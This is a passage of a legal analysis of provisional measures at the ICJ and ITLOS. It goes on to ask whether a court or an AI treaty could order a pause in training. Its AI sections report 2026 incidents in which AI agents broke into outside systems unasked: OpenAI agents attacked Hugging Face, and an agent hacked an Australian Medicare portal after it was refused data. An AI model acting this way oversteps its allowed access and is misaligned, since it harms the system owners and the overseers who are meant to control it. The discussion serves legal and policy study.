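When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, President Vladimir Putin said the aim was to protect people in the east of the country from a genocide by the government in Kyiv. Ukraine could not sue Russia for aggression at the ICJ because Russia had not accepted the court's general jurisdiction. Two days after the invasion, Ukraine sued under the Genocide Convention instead, unusually asking the court to declare that Ukraine had not committed genocide and that Russia therefore could not rely on the Convention to use force against it.

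Russia did not attend the hearing on 7 March. It wrote to the court that it was acting in self-defence under the UN Charter and that the Convention was irrelevant. On 16 March the judges noted that they had no evidence of genocide by Ukraine. They also doubted that the Convention allows one state to use force on another's territory to prevent or punish an alleged genocide. They concluded that Ukraine had a plausible right not to be subjected to Russian military operations for that purpose.

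By 13 votes to two, the court ordered Russia to suspend immediately the military operations it had begun on 24 February, and to ensure that any forces it directed or supported took no steps to further them. The Russian and Chinese judges voted against. All 15 judges voted to order both states not to aggravate the dispute. Ukraine also asked the court to make Russia report on its compliance, but the court declined.

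Judge Bennouna was not convinced that the drafters of the Genocide Convention had meant to cover a claim like Ukraine's, but he voted for the order because, he wrote, the tragedy of the situation compelled him. This reverses the idea of a sliding scale, because the gravity of the danger made up for a weak legal claim.

The day after the order, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia could not take it into account, and the fighting continued.

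On 2 February 2024 the court ruled on Russia's objections to its jurisdiction. It agreed to hear Ukraine's claim that Ukraine had committed no genocide. But by 12 votes to four it declined to hear the claims that Russia had breached the Genocide Convention by using force and by recognising two breakaway regions as states. The judges reasoned that a state which falsely accuses another of genocide and then invades it may well be breaking international law, but that the Convention does not contain the relevant rules on the use of force and the recognition of states.

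The right that justified the suspension therefore did not exist under the Convention. The error had little to do with the evidence, since nobody disputed that Russia was attacking Ukraine. The judges had accepted a possible reading of the Convention, then found it wrong after full argument. Beamguard uses the case to argue for Bhandari's stricter test, but only the legal half of that test could have changed the result. To apply it in March 2022, while Russian troops were fighting near Kyiv, the judges would have had to study the Convention about as closely as they did two years later.

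Obeying the order would not have deprived Russia of anything it was entitled to, because the UN Charter already prohibited the invasion. An order to suspend a lawful activity would be much harder to defend if the right it protected later turned out not to exist.

### How long measures last and how they change

Provisional measures at the ICJ have no expiry date and normally last until the court gives its final judgment or finds that it has no jurisdiction. Bosnia obtained its first order in April 1993 and its judgment in February 2007, so the order lasted nearly 14 years.

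The order against Myanmar lasted from 23 January 2020 to 19 November 2026. *ICJ*, a page by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in the country, gives the dates of the stages in the case. The court dealt with Myanmar's objections to jurisdiction until 2022, and the written arguments on the merits continued until December 2024. The judges then waited more than a year to hold the hearings and took almost ten more months to reach a decision. None of these steps required the court to review whether the order was still justified.

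Under Article 76 of its Rules, the ICJ may revoke or modify measures at any time, at a party's request or on its own initiative, if "some change in the situation" justifies it. The court must give both parties a chance to comment. A state that wants stronger measures has to show such a change and then meet the usual conditions again, including urgency.

In Costa Rica's dispute with Nicaragua over Isla Portillos, for example, the court ordered both states in March 2011 to keep their personnel out of the disputed wetland. In 2013 Costa Rica complained that organised groups of young Nicaraguans were staying there and asked the court to modify the order. In July the judges accepted that the situation had changed, but saw no urgent risk of irreparable harm and left the measures as they were. Satellite images then showed two new channels in the wetland, and Costa Rica filed a new request. In November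 the court ordered Nicaragua to stop all dredging there, fill a trench on the beach within two weeks and report on what it had done.

Article 290 of UNCLOS similarly lets a party ask for measures to be modified or revoked once the circumstances that justified them have changed or ceased to exist. Measures under paragraph 5 also tend not to last as long, because the arbitrators can soon reconsider them.

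Both systems favour the applicant once it has its order. A respondent that thinks the judges were wrong from the start can't appeal. It has to point to something new or win on jurisdiction, which took Russia almost two years. The applicant does not have to keep showing that its claim is plausible. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights is more active, and Beamguard describes how it holds periodic hearings on compliance and may adjust its measures afterwards. In 2020 the ICJ set up a committee of three judges to monitor its own measures, but the committee checks whether the respondent is obeying, not whether the order is still needed.

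### How often states obey

After the ICJ's order of June 1973, France went on testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere that July and August, and again from June to September 1974. It then announced that it had finished atmospheric testing and would test underground instead. In December 1974 the court held, by nine votes to six, that these public statements bound France and left nothing to decide. Australia had got what it sued for, although France never obeyed the interim order. It is hard to tell whether the order hastened the end of the atmospheric tests, because France was under political pressure from much of the Pacific anyway.

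*The New Compliance Monitoring Powers of the International Court of Justice* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) puts non-compliance with the substance of ICJ measures since LaGrand at around 50 per cent of cases, and compliance with purely procedural duties, such as filing a report, at 100 per cent. Beamguard also puts compliance at about half and says it is falling. Neither piece explains which cases it counts or how to classify doubtful ones, so the figure is only a rough guide.

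In many cases, it is unclear whether a state complied. In May 2019 ITLOS ordered Russia to release three Ukrainian naval vessels and their crews immediately. The sailors went home in September, in a prisoner exchange, and Russia returned the ships in November. A researcher could record this as compliance, as late compliance, or as a bargain that had little to do with the tribunal. A state may also carry out only some of the measures in an order. Even full compliance doesn't prove that the order had any effect, since the state may never have planned to do what the order forbade.

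The same government can respond differently to similar orders. In 2003 the ICJ told the United States not to execute three Mexican prisoners while Mexico's case about consular rights was pending, and all three were alive when the court gave judgment the next year. In July 2008 the court made a similar order for five prisoners, and Texas executed one of them, José Medellín, within three weeks.

The court's own findings are firmer than the percentages. It has found breaches of its measures in at least seven judgments.

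| Finding | Respondent and order | The breach |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | United States, 1999 | Failed to do what it could to keep Walter LaGrand alive |
| 2005 | Uganda, 2000 | Violated human rights and the laws of war in the Congo |
| 2007 | Serbia, 1993 | Did not try to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica |
| 2009 | United States, 2008 | Let Texas execute Medellín |
| 2015 | Nicaragua, 2011 | Dug two new channels and kept troops in the disputed area |
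| January 2024 | Russia, 2017 | Kept the ban on the Mejlis and aggravated the dispute |
| 2026 | Myanmar, 2020 | Failed to preserve evidence |

These are the minimum, because the court usually considers compliance only when a case reaches judgment, and many cases settle or fail on jurisdiction before then.

In January 2024, the court ruled on Ukraine's older case against Russia, about terrorism financing and racial discrimination. It held that Ukraine had not proved that the ban on the Crimean Tatars' Mejlis was racial discrimination, but that Russia had breached the 2017 interim order by keeping the ban. Russia had to obey the order even though the right behind it had not been violated. Similarly, in Medellín's case, the court rejected Mexico's main request but unanimously found that the United States had broken the interim order.

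By ten votes to five, the court also held that Russia had breached its duty not to aggravate the dispute when it recognised the two breakaway regions and invaded Ukraine, because these acts had destroyed the trust needed for a settlement. In 2017 it would have been hard to predict that a general clause in an order about schools and a representative council would cover a full-scale war. That breadth may be a reason for judges to include the clause more often, but it makes it very hard for a respondent to foresee what the duty will require.

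Applicants gain little from a finding that a state breached provisional measures. By the time the court ruled in 2015, Nicaragua had admitted that digging the channels broke the order. The court considered a declaration of the breach sufficient and refused, by 12 votes to four, to make Nicaragua pay the legal costs the breach had caused Costa Rica. In 2018 it awarded Costa Rica about $379,000 for all the damage Nicaragua had done in the area.

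### Myanmar's compliance with the order of 2020

In its November 2026 judgment, the International Court of Justice dealt with Myanmar's compliance with the provisional measures in a separate part, after the remedies for genocide. It considered the duties to prevent genocidal acts, to restrain the army and other armed groups, and to preserve evidence, in that order.

The genocide finding did not settle the first two because it concerned the clearance operations of 2017, more than two years before the court made the order. To prove a breach, The Gambia needed evidence of what Myanmar had done, or failed to prevent, after January 2020.

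The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar reports that Myanmar breached the third measure by failing to prevent the destruction of evidence and ensure its preservation. In 2020 the court had declined to order Myanmar to admit UN investigators. UK Human Rights Blog argued that such an order would have helped the people trying to establish who was responsible, since Myanmar had already kept a UN mission out and concealed evidence. The reported breach makes that criticism look fair, because investigators in the country could have recorded the sites and warned the judges before the evidence was destroyed.

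A state can also benefit from disobeying an order to preserve evidence, because the applicant in a genocide case must meet a very high standard of proof and cannot use evidence that has been destroyed. A court can draw adverse inferences against the state that controlled the evidence, which is a much stronger deterrent than a declaration of breach at the end of the case.

The remedies that the Mechanism lists are for the breaches of the Genocide Convention, and none is specific to the lost evidence. Myanmar must pass legislation that gives full effect to the Convention, investigate suspects and prosecute them where warranted, allow the Rohingya to return safely, and compensate them. It has two years to report on their return and on the amount of compensation.

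The court also ordered Myanmar to guarantee that it would not repeat its conduct. EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026) explains that the judges used to presume that a state would not repeat an act once they had declared it wrongful. In practice, a state could lose that presumption only by openly defying provisional measures. In Myanmar's case, the judges relied instead on the continuing exclusion of the Rohingya and Myanmar's persistent denial that they had suffered any harm.

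A week after the judgment, Myanmar's leader, Min Aung Hlaing, said his government would not comply with the "inappropriate" parts of it, according to *Myanmar won't comply with 'inappropriate' parts of genocide ruling* (2026), an AFP report.

### Publishing the reports

Myanmar did meet its reporting duty, filing all twelve reports due by the end of 2025. The Gambia could comment on each one, but for almost six years nobody else could read them.

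On 17 December 2025 the ICJ announced a change to Article 78 of its Rules, which had only let the court request information about the implementation of its measures. The new version, in force since 2 February 2026, expressly lets the court require reports within a time limit. The court must publish each report, in whole or in part, as soon as possible after asking the parties for their views, unless a party objects and the court decides against publication.

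The court released Myanmar's reports, almost 1,600 pages, on 12 January 2026, before the rule had taken effect. Neither state objected, so the case did not show how much weight the judges will give to an objection. Völkerrechtsblog notes that the judges have never published a state's written pleadings against its express wish, although the rule on pleadings does not let parties veto publication. If the judges treat compliance reports the same way, respondents with the most to hide will be able to keep their reports secret by objecting.

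The ICJ published twelve of Myanmar's reports at once, on the first day of the final hearings, too late for outsiders to use the earlier ones to press Myanmar to do better. ITLOS has put the reports in several recent cases on its website, sometimes immediately. Prompt publication would let aid agencies and survivors compare a government's account with what they can see. But it can't make a government obey, and Myanmar filed every report on time while breaking the order it was reporting on.

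### The Security Council

The ICJ has no means of enforcing its decisions. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, if a state fails to carry out a judgment, the other party may turn to the Security Council, which can recommend or decide on measures to enforce it. The article mentions only judgments, so lawyers disagree about whether it covers provisional measures. The Statute requires the court to notify the Council of every order for provisional measures, but does not require the Council to act.

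The Security Council's five permanent members can also veto a resolution against themselves or a state they want to protect. Russia could have blocked any attempt to enforce the order of March 2022, and the United States vetoed Nicaragua's attempt in 1986 to enforce a final judgment against it. Beamguard attributes 15 of the 26 most recent provisional measures to the Council's paralysis or lack of interest. States therefore often bring the court crises on which the Council, which might enforce the court's orders, has already failed to act.

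An order may fail even when the Security Council supports it. In April 1993, the ICJ ordered Serbia to do everything in its power to prevent genocide in Bosnia. Eight days later, the Council took note of the order in a resolution that declared Srebrenica a safe area. Bosnian Serb forces captured the town in July 1995 and murdered more than 7,000 men and boys.

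## Whether an existing court could order a pause in AI training

A training pause is a temporary halt to the training of AI models above some stated size or capability. No state has asked the ICJ or ITLOS to order one. An applicant that wanted such an order would have to establish six things:

1. The court has jurisdiction over a state that hosts a leading AI developer.
2. The applicant has a plausible right under international law that AI development threatens.
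3. The host state answers for what a private company does on its territory.
4. The harm to the applicant's right would be irreparable.
5. The harm is imminent.
6. A halt to training would protect the right, and limits on testing or use would not be enough.

The low threshold of plausibility helps with only one of these. Jurisdiction would end most possible cases before the judges got to it.

### What the host states have accepted

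Most of the leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are American, and their closest rivals are mostly Chinese. Google DeepMind is based in London and Mistral in Paris. The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* lists 74 states that have accepted the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction. Of the United States, China, the United Kingdom and France, only the United Kingdom is on the list.

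| Host state | General declaration at the ICJ | UNCLOS |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None since 1986 | Not a party |
| China | None | Party; arbitration by default; excludes disputes over boundaries and military activities |
| United Kingdom | Yes, with exceptions | Party; has chosen the ICJ; excludes disputes over military activities |
| France | None since 1974 | Party; arbitration by default; excludes disputes over boundaries and military activities |

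France gave up its declaration about six months after the court ordered provisional measures against it in Nuclear Tests, and the United States gave up its own after the judges agreed in 1984 to hear Nicaragua's case against it. The People's Republic of China has never made a declaration, and in 1972 it disowned the one the Nationalist government had made in 1946.

The British declaration, which appears in the International Court of Justice's *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2017), covers disputes that arose after 1 January 1987, on condition of reciprocity. But it excludes disputes with current and former members of the Commonwealth, so Australia, Canada, India and Nigeria could not use it. Other applicants must give six months' written notice before they file. The text that the International Court of Justice publishes also lets Britain add new exceptions that take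 effect at once. A state that announced a case about AI would therefore give Britain half a year to exclude disputes about AI. (Canada reserves the same power to change its terms, as the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl records.)

The Gambia, South Africa and Ukraine relied on the dispute clause in Article IX of the Genocide Convention, but that clause would not give the Court jurisdiction over the two largest hosts of AI training. China does not accept it, and the United States accepts the clause only for cases to which it specifically consents.

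Sudan's case against the United Arab Emirates shows that the gravity of an accusation helps little at this step. In March 2025 Sudan accused the Emirates of breaching the Genocide Convention by supporting the Rapid Support Forces, a militia that was attacking the Masalit people of West Darfur. The Emirates had joined the Convention in 2005 with a reservation to Article IX. Sudan argued that the reservation was too vague to exclude its case, and that if it did exclude the case, it was invalid because the court is pivotal to making the Convention effective.

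In its order of 5 May in *Sudan v. United Arab Emirates* (2025), the International Court of Justice said it was deeply concerned about the "unfolding human tragedy" in Sudan. But it found that the reservation was clear, and that it was valid because it excluded only one way of settling disputes and left the duties about genocide untouched. The court did not examine plausibility, harm or urgency. It refused the measures by 14 votes to two and removed the case from its list by nine votes to seven. In its press release, the International Court of Justice (2025) recalled that states must obey the Convention whether or not they have accepted the court's jurisdiction. Likewise, the United States may well owe other countries a duty to control dangerous AI development, but they could not bring it before the court for breaching that duty.

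States can bring claims against China, Britain and France under UNCLOS, but only in disputes about the sea. In May 2024 ITLOS advised that greenhouse gas emissions count as marine pollution, so a small island state could perhaps challenge the emissions from data centres where companies train models. That would be a real claim, but a poor way to pause training, because the company could comply by switching to cleaner power and keep training.

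Britain and France are also subject to the European Court of Human Rights, which can order binding interim measures when an individual applies. It mostly uses them to stop deportations and extraditions, and only where there is an imminent risk of irreparable harm. An applicant seeking a pause in AI training there would avoid the problem of state consent but would have difficulty showing that the harm was imminent.

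### The duty to prevent harm abroad

Even if a host state consented to the court's jurisdiction, the applicant would have to rely mainly on customary law, because no treaty in force prohibits the training of large models. Its strongest basis would be the duty to prevent significant harm across borders. Researchers have drafted treaties that would prohibit such training, such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

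The duty to prevent harm to other states grew out of a dispute about a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms in Washington State. In 1941 arbitrators held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another. The ICJ took up the idea in 1949, when it held that Albania should have warned British warships about mines in Albanian waters. In its 2010 pulp mills judgment, the court described prevention as a duty of due diligence. A state must make proper efforts to avert the harm, by regulating the activity and enforcing its rules, but it does not have to guarantee that no harm will occur.

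The court gave its fullest account of the duty in its unanimous advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. It held that customary law requires states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system, and called the standard stringent. The care required depends on how likely and how severe the harm would be. Scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

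An applicant would want to apply all of this to AI, as some scholars already do. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states have a legal obligation to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law and combine it with the right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as not to kill them. This duty to protect is not limited to threats from human beings, since the European Court of Human Rights has applied it to a natural disaster. On their account, the duty also covers people abroad. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that states can be responsible for significant damage to people elsewhere if the activity takes place on their territory.

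Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* makes a more cautious claim, that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they let companies develop and deploy AI agents on their territory.

The caution is justified because the climate opinion concerned the environment and could draw on decades of assessments whose summaries governments had approved line by line. Nothing comparable exists for catastrophic AI risk. The UN's International Law Commission limited its 2001 draft rules on hazardous activities to harm through "physical consequences", a phrase that covers a chemical leak more clearly than a hacked database. In 2021 the British government said that state practice did not yet support a specific duty of due diligence in cyberspace. Relying on the right to life is also difficult, because the UN covenant that protects it does not give the ICJ jurisdiction over disputes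 between states.

Still, an applicant needs to show only a possible right. The Commission's draft expressly counts "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm" as a risk that states must try to prevent, and an AI system that caused mass death would have sufficient physical consequences to fall within the draft. That would probably satisfy the weaker reading of plausibility. Under the stronger reading, the applicant would also need some evidence that the host state was not taking proper care. Druzin and colleagues provide part of this evidence, noting that the Trump administration revoked the previous government's order on AI safety and that California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024. The United States could answer that the revoked order had never addressed extinction and that several of its states regulate AI.

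The General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on states' obligations to each other over AI, as it did for climate change. This would avoid the problem of consent, because advisory proceedings have no respondent. But the court could not order a state to pause training while it prepared the opinion, because provisional measures under Article 41 protect the rights of parties, and advisory proceedings have none. The climate opinion took 28 months from the request. An opinion on AI would not be binding either, though it could make a later claim more plausible.

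### Answering for a private company

International law does not normally treat a company's conduct as the conduct of the state where it operates. A state is responsible for a private developer's acts if it directs or controls them, which the American government does not generally do with OpenAI or Anthropic. Holding a state responsible for the acts of AI agents is harder still, because those acts are "not directly attributable to a state", according to Just Security, and a state is usually responsible only for harm it could foresee.

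The applicant can avoid most of this by basing its claim on the government's own failure to regulate. Canada was held responsible for the smelter at Trail even though a private company owned it. In the climate opinion, the ICJ said that a state may commit a wrong if it fails to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) similarly argues that a state may in some cases be responsible for failing to protect civilians from being killed by non-state actors, and that these actors would probably include AI.

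An interim order would likewise address the host state rather than the company. It would tell the state to stop the training, just as the ITLOS chamber told Ghana to prevent new drilling by the oil companies it had licensed. The host government might not be able to do so quickly. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that an ICJ judgment was not directly enforceable in American courts, and that the president could not make Texas obey it on his own authority. To carry out an ICJ order to halt a training run, a president would need a power granted by Congress. Without one, training would continue, though the United States would still be responsible under international law for failing to comply.

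### Irreparable, but imminent?

Irreparability is the easiest condition for the applicant to meet, because no judgment could compensate for mass death. Tran (2026) writes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that no single state could remedy the consequences of a catastrophe caused by AI. But Tran also notes that experts dispute how likely such catastrophes are, and how and when they would happen. A judge would need to know these things to find that the risk is real and imminent.

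The applicant's best new evidence is from the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside computer systems without anyone asking them to. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. An article on AI and cyber operations in Just Security treats these incidents as real-world evidence that misalignment, meaning behaviour that developers did not intend, is already present. In September the heads of several major AI companies asked the United Nations to regulate the technology. A court could give their request some weight as a warning from the people who build the systems, although it is not an admission by the state.

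The respondent's best reply comes from the same article, which describes the break-ins as bounded warning shots from which people can recover "at little cost". The break-ins show that agents can ignore limits, but unauthorised entry into a database is far from the deaths of millions.

For that further step, the applicant would have to rely on forecasts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher 2025), a report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the loss of human control as the default result of building AI much smarter than people, which it says might happen in the 2020s or 2030s. According to Druzin and colleagues, most experts who warn about extinction do not go so far, saying instead that the probability is unclear and that this is no reason to ignore the danger. In a 2022 survey that Druzin and colleagues cite, over a third of the researchers who answered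 thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century, but a risk spread over a century is hard to call imminent.

The length of ICJ cases helps the applicant. If a case filed now took as long as The Gambia's, a danger expected in 2030 or 2032 would arise before the final decision. The shorter time horizon at ITLOS would usually exclude such a danger.

The ICJ refused Argentina's request in 2006 because the pollution it feared, though only about a year away, was not imminent. The judges would probably refuse a general request about frontier AI today for the same reason, and because nobody could identify which training run was dangerous. A request about a particular model would have a better chance, especially if it included the developer's own test results. If those showed that the model was escaping its restrictions and was about to become much more capable, the applicant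 could identify a specific step that might be impossible to undo. Without such results, the judges would have to choose between competing forecasts.

Druzin and colleagues recognise this difficulty in human rights law, where the European Court has required a "real and immediate risk" to the lives of identified people before a state must protect them from attack. They want a broader, precautionary test for threats to society as a whole. That test is reasonable as a general duty on governments, but it is less convincing as a ground for interim measures because it would remove the main condition that separates an emergency from an ordinary lawsuit about regulation.

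### Why training, and not testing or use?

Even if the rest of the case for a pause succeeded, the judges would ask why they should stop training when they could restrict what companies do with their models. A trained model harms nobody while it is stored on a disk with no network access.

The applicant can answer that training is the last step a judge can reliably stop, for two good reasons. First, agents can act on the world during training and internal testing, long before a company releases anything. Second, once a very capable model exists, someone can steal or copy it, and no court can then undo that.

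But each answer supports a narrower order before it supports a pause. A court worried about agents gaining access to outside systems could require the host state to keep unreleased models off the internet. A court worried about theft could require better security. In 1941, the Trail arbitrators let the smelter keep operating but limited its fumes and required continued measurement of them. A training pause would also leave every existing model running, including the ones that broke into outside systems in 2026.

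Another weakness of ordering one state to pause is that its rivals would continue training. Sebutinde objected to an order that would have stopped Israel but not Hamas, and the United States, as respondent, would raise much the same objection about China. Barnett and Scher, who are among the strongest advocates of a halt, want it to be internationally coordinated. They also want governments to first build the means to monitor and enforce it, which they call an "Off Switch". An ICJ order would come without that coordination or the means to monitor and enforce a halt.

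A pause would also seriously harm an innocent respondent. Japan could catch its tuna later, but a company that stopped training for the length of an ICJ case would probably never recover its position, and the public would wait years for whatever benefits its models might have brought. The judges would also lack an agreed figure like the tuna quotas, so they would have to invent a threshold or appoint experts to find one.

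A halt could be the only adequate measure in some circumstances, for instance if a model learned to defeat its developer's containment during training. The applicant would have to prove something close to that, and the developer would hold the evidence.

### Australia v. United States: the Medicare portal

The first known break-in by an AI agent into the Australian government's computer systems is a useful test case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme.

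The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or passwords. The company's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which suggests that the breach happened in one of those runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address for tips from the public, and officials first noticed the email the next day.

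ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press report, dates the breach to 18 July, but the tabled documents are the better source. According to the report, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government. His deputy, Richard Marles, said the information was not particularly sensitive and had since become public. OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend.

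Suppose Australia asked the ICJ to order the United States to halt the training of OpenAI's most capable models. Australia has accepted the court's general jurisdiction (its declaration is in the Centre for International Law's *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2019)), but the United States has not. Both countries have joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, but it allows disputes to go to the ICJ only if both parties agree. Under the court's Rules, if an application relies only on the other state's future consent, the court sends it to that state and takes no further action until that state consents. Without that consent, Australia would not get a hearing, whereas Sudan did because it had a treaty clause to argue about.

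If the United States did agree, Australia would have a fairly strong legal case. It could claim a right not to have the United States knowingly let its territory be used for intrusions into Australian government systems. That right is plausible, though Britain's doubts about due diligence in cyberspace show that it is open to dispute. The evidence of what the agent did would be better than the evidence in most requests for provisional measures, because it comes from the company itself.

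The evidence against the American government would be weaker. Australia would have to show what Washington knew or should have known, and what it failed to do. That would be difficult for the June breach, because nothing like it had happened to Australia before. It would be much easier for a second breach, after the attack on Hugging Face and Albanese's public protest. The harm must also be significant, and the loss of some unpublished statistics about health spending probably is not.

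Australia could not rely on the June breach to show irreparable prejudice, since the government has closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. It would have to argue that another agent might take patient records. That argument has some force, because medical records cannot be made confidential again once they are disclosed, and the ICJ took a similar view of Timor-Leste's legal papers in 2014. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems were potentially compromised, which would help to show that the danger extended beyond one badly protected website.

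To argue that the case is not urgent, the United States would point to OpenAI's response. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that in October the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new internal measures against rogue agents. Those measures may well reduce the risk, but they lack the legal force of Ecuador's promise to Mexico because they come from a company. Only the American government could give the court an assurance that bound the United States, and it could keep that assurance only if it could supervise OpenAI's agents.

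The request for a training pause would then fail because it lacks a link to Australia's complaint. Australia complains that an agent without normal safeguards could reach the internet and attack a government server, and that almost twelve weeks passed before anyone told the Australian government. Halting the training of larger models would address neither problem. Australia would do much better to request measures that address them. The court could order the United States to ensure that developers keep such agents away from foreign government systems, preserve logs of what the agents did, and report any breach within days. Judges who ordered Britain to share information about its nuclear plant would readily accept the reporting requirement, and a respondent that had done nothing wrong would lose little by complying.

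Australia has turned to its own law instead. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reported that Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within fixed times. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that new AI laws could start in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government wanted a dedicated regulator and significant penalties. Australia can pass these laws without American consent, though it may need American help to enforce them against a company based in San Francisco.

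## Plausibility as the trigger for an emergency pause in an AI treaty

States could write a treaty that allows an emergency pause in AI training. States that host AI training would accept the authority of a tribunal or technical body by joining, and the treaty would set the limits on training, so an applicant would avoid most of the obstacles it would face at the ICJ. The negotiators would still have to decide how much evidence of danger is enough to stop a training run. They could borrow the low standard for provisional measures, so that plausible danger justifies a short pause and only fuller proof can extend it.

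### What the published drafts provide

No such treaty exists, but researchers have published drafts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems whose training takes more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The ban would apply without proof that a particular model is dangerous. Each state would also have to test emergency plans for halting dangerous development, for example by stopping a run just before or after it crosses the limit. The draft sets no standard of evidence for halting a smaller run that looks dangerous, though lifting the ban would require "compelling evidence" that an international agency could build human-level AI safely. The parties would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, without a tribunal of their own.

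A size limit is easy to check but only a rough guide to danger. The proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) set thresholds for regulation from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The paper's own proposal therefore uses size only as a first filter. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would examine each large model during its development, and governments would have to pause the work if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. The institutes should also be convinced that the risk is not unacceptable. But an inconclusive test may leave an institute unable to reach either conclusion. A plausibility standard could fill this gap by allowing a pause while the institute investigates further.

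The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", a technical body could pause the run, or a whole class of runs, until it judged that continuing was safe.

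This threshold is probably lower than plausibility, since a behaviour can worry an inspector without suggesting any route to serious harm. The article does not define "worrisome", set an end date for the pause or give the developer a hearing. But the United States and China could each veto any decision of the technical body, so either could cancel a pause in its own training. The low threshold would therefore restrain every country except the two with the most advanced AI.

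Another emergency power in the same draft does have a time limit. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could change the size limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. This is close to allowing a short measure on thin evidence and then requiring a fuller decision, although the draft doesn't apply this procedure to pauses.

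For suspected violations, the draft uses different standards. The council could send inspectors to a site on "credible information". As a last resort, a state could sabotage or bomb another's data centres on "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The draft defines neither phrase. An accused state would have five days to explain itself, after which its accuser could take the matter to the council. Because the council decides by consensus, it could never find the United States or China in breach without that country's agreement, and there is no independent tribunal.

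The drafts also differ on how restrictions end. The Institute's agreement has unlimited duration, and a state that left would have to give 12 months' notice and give up its large clusters of AI chips. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found that none sets criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has served its purpose. Finke recommends a five-year term with a possible two-year extension. During the five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits.

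Finke would also let a state withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken roughly that long, and a state might need to leave if someone outside the treaty were building one. Such a short notice period limits what a tribunal can do in an emergency, because a state that objected to a year-long pause could leave the treaty after four months.

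### Weighing the two possible mistakes

American law offers a way to work out how much evidence an interim order needs. In 1978 the legal scholar John Leubsdorf argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that judges who rule before a trial will sometimes be wrong, and should choose the course that minimises the irreparable loss of rights they can expect from such errors. Judge Richard Posner put a similar idea into a formula in 1986, in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products*, a dispute between a maker of surgical staplers and its distributor. A judge should grant a preliminary injunction if

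P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

Here P is the probability that the applicant will win at trial, Hp is the harm to the applicant if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. Posner presented the formula as a summary of factors that courts already considered, and did not expect judges to put exact numbers into it. Judge Luther Swygert, dissenting, disliked the attempt to reduce a complex body of law to simple mathematics.

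For an emergency pause, let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm of not pausing, and C the cost of a needless pause. If a pause would avert the harm, the tribunal should order one when pH > (1 − p)C. Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + H) > C, so the threshold is

p* = C / (C + H)

If the disaster would be nine times as harmful as a needless pause, the tribunal should pause training whenever the danger is more than 10 per cent likely. If it would be 99 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. A tribunal that waited until the danger was more likely than not would in effect be treating a needless pause as at least as harmful as the disaster. This is the best argument for a low threshold, and it fills a gap in the ICJ's case law, because the Court has never openly accepted a lower probability on the ground that the harm would be graver.

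But as H grows without limit, p* falls towards zero, so under the formula any allegation would justify a pause if the alleged disaster were big enough. An applicant could then win by alleging a worse disaster instead of finding better evidence.

One partial answer is that the cost of a pause may also be very large, for example if it delayed important medicines or let a less careful rival take the lead. The decision depends on the ratio of H to C, and if a pause made the same disaster more likely elsewhere, C would grow along with H.

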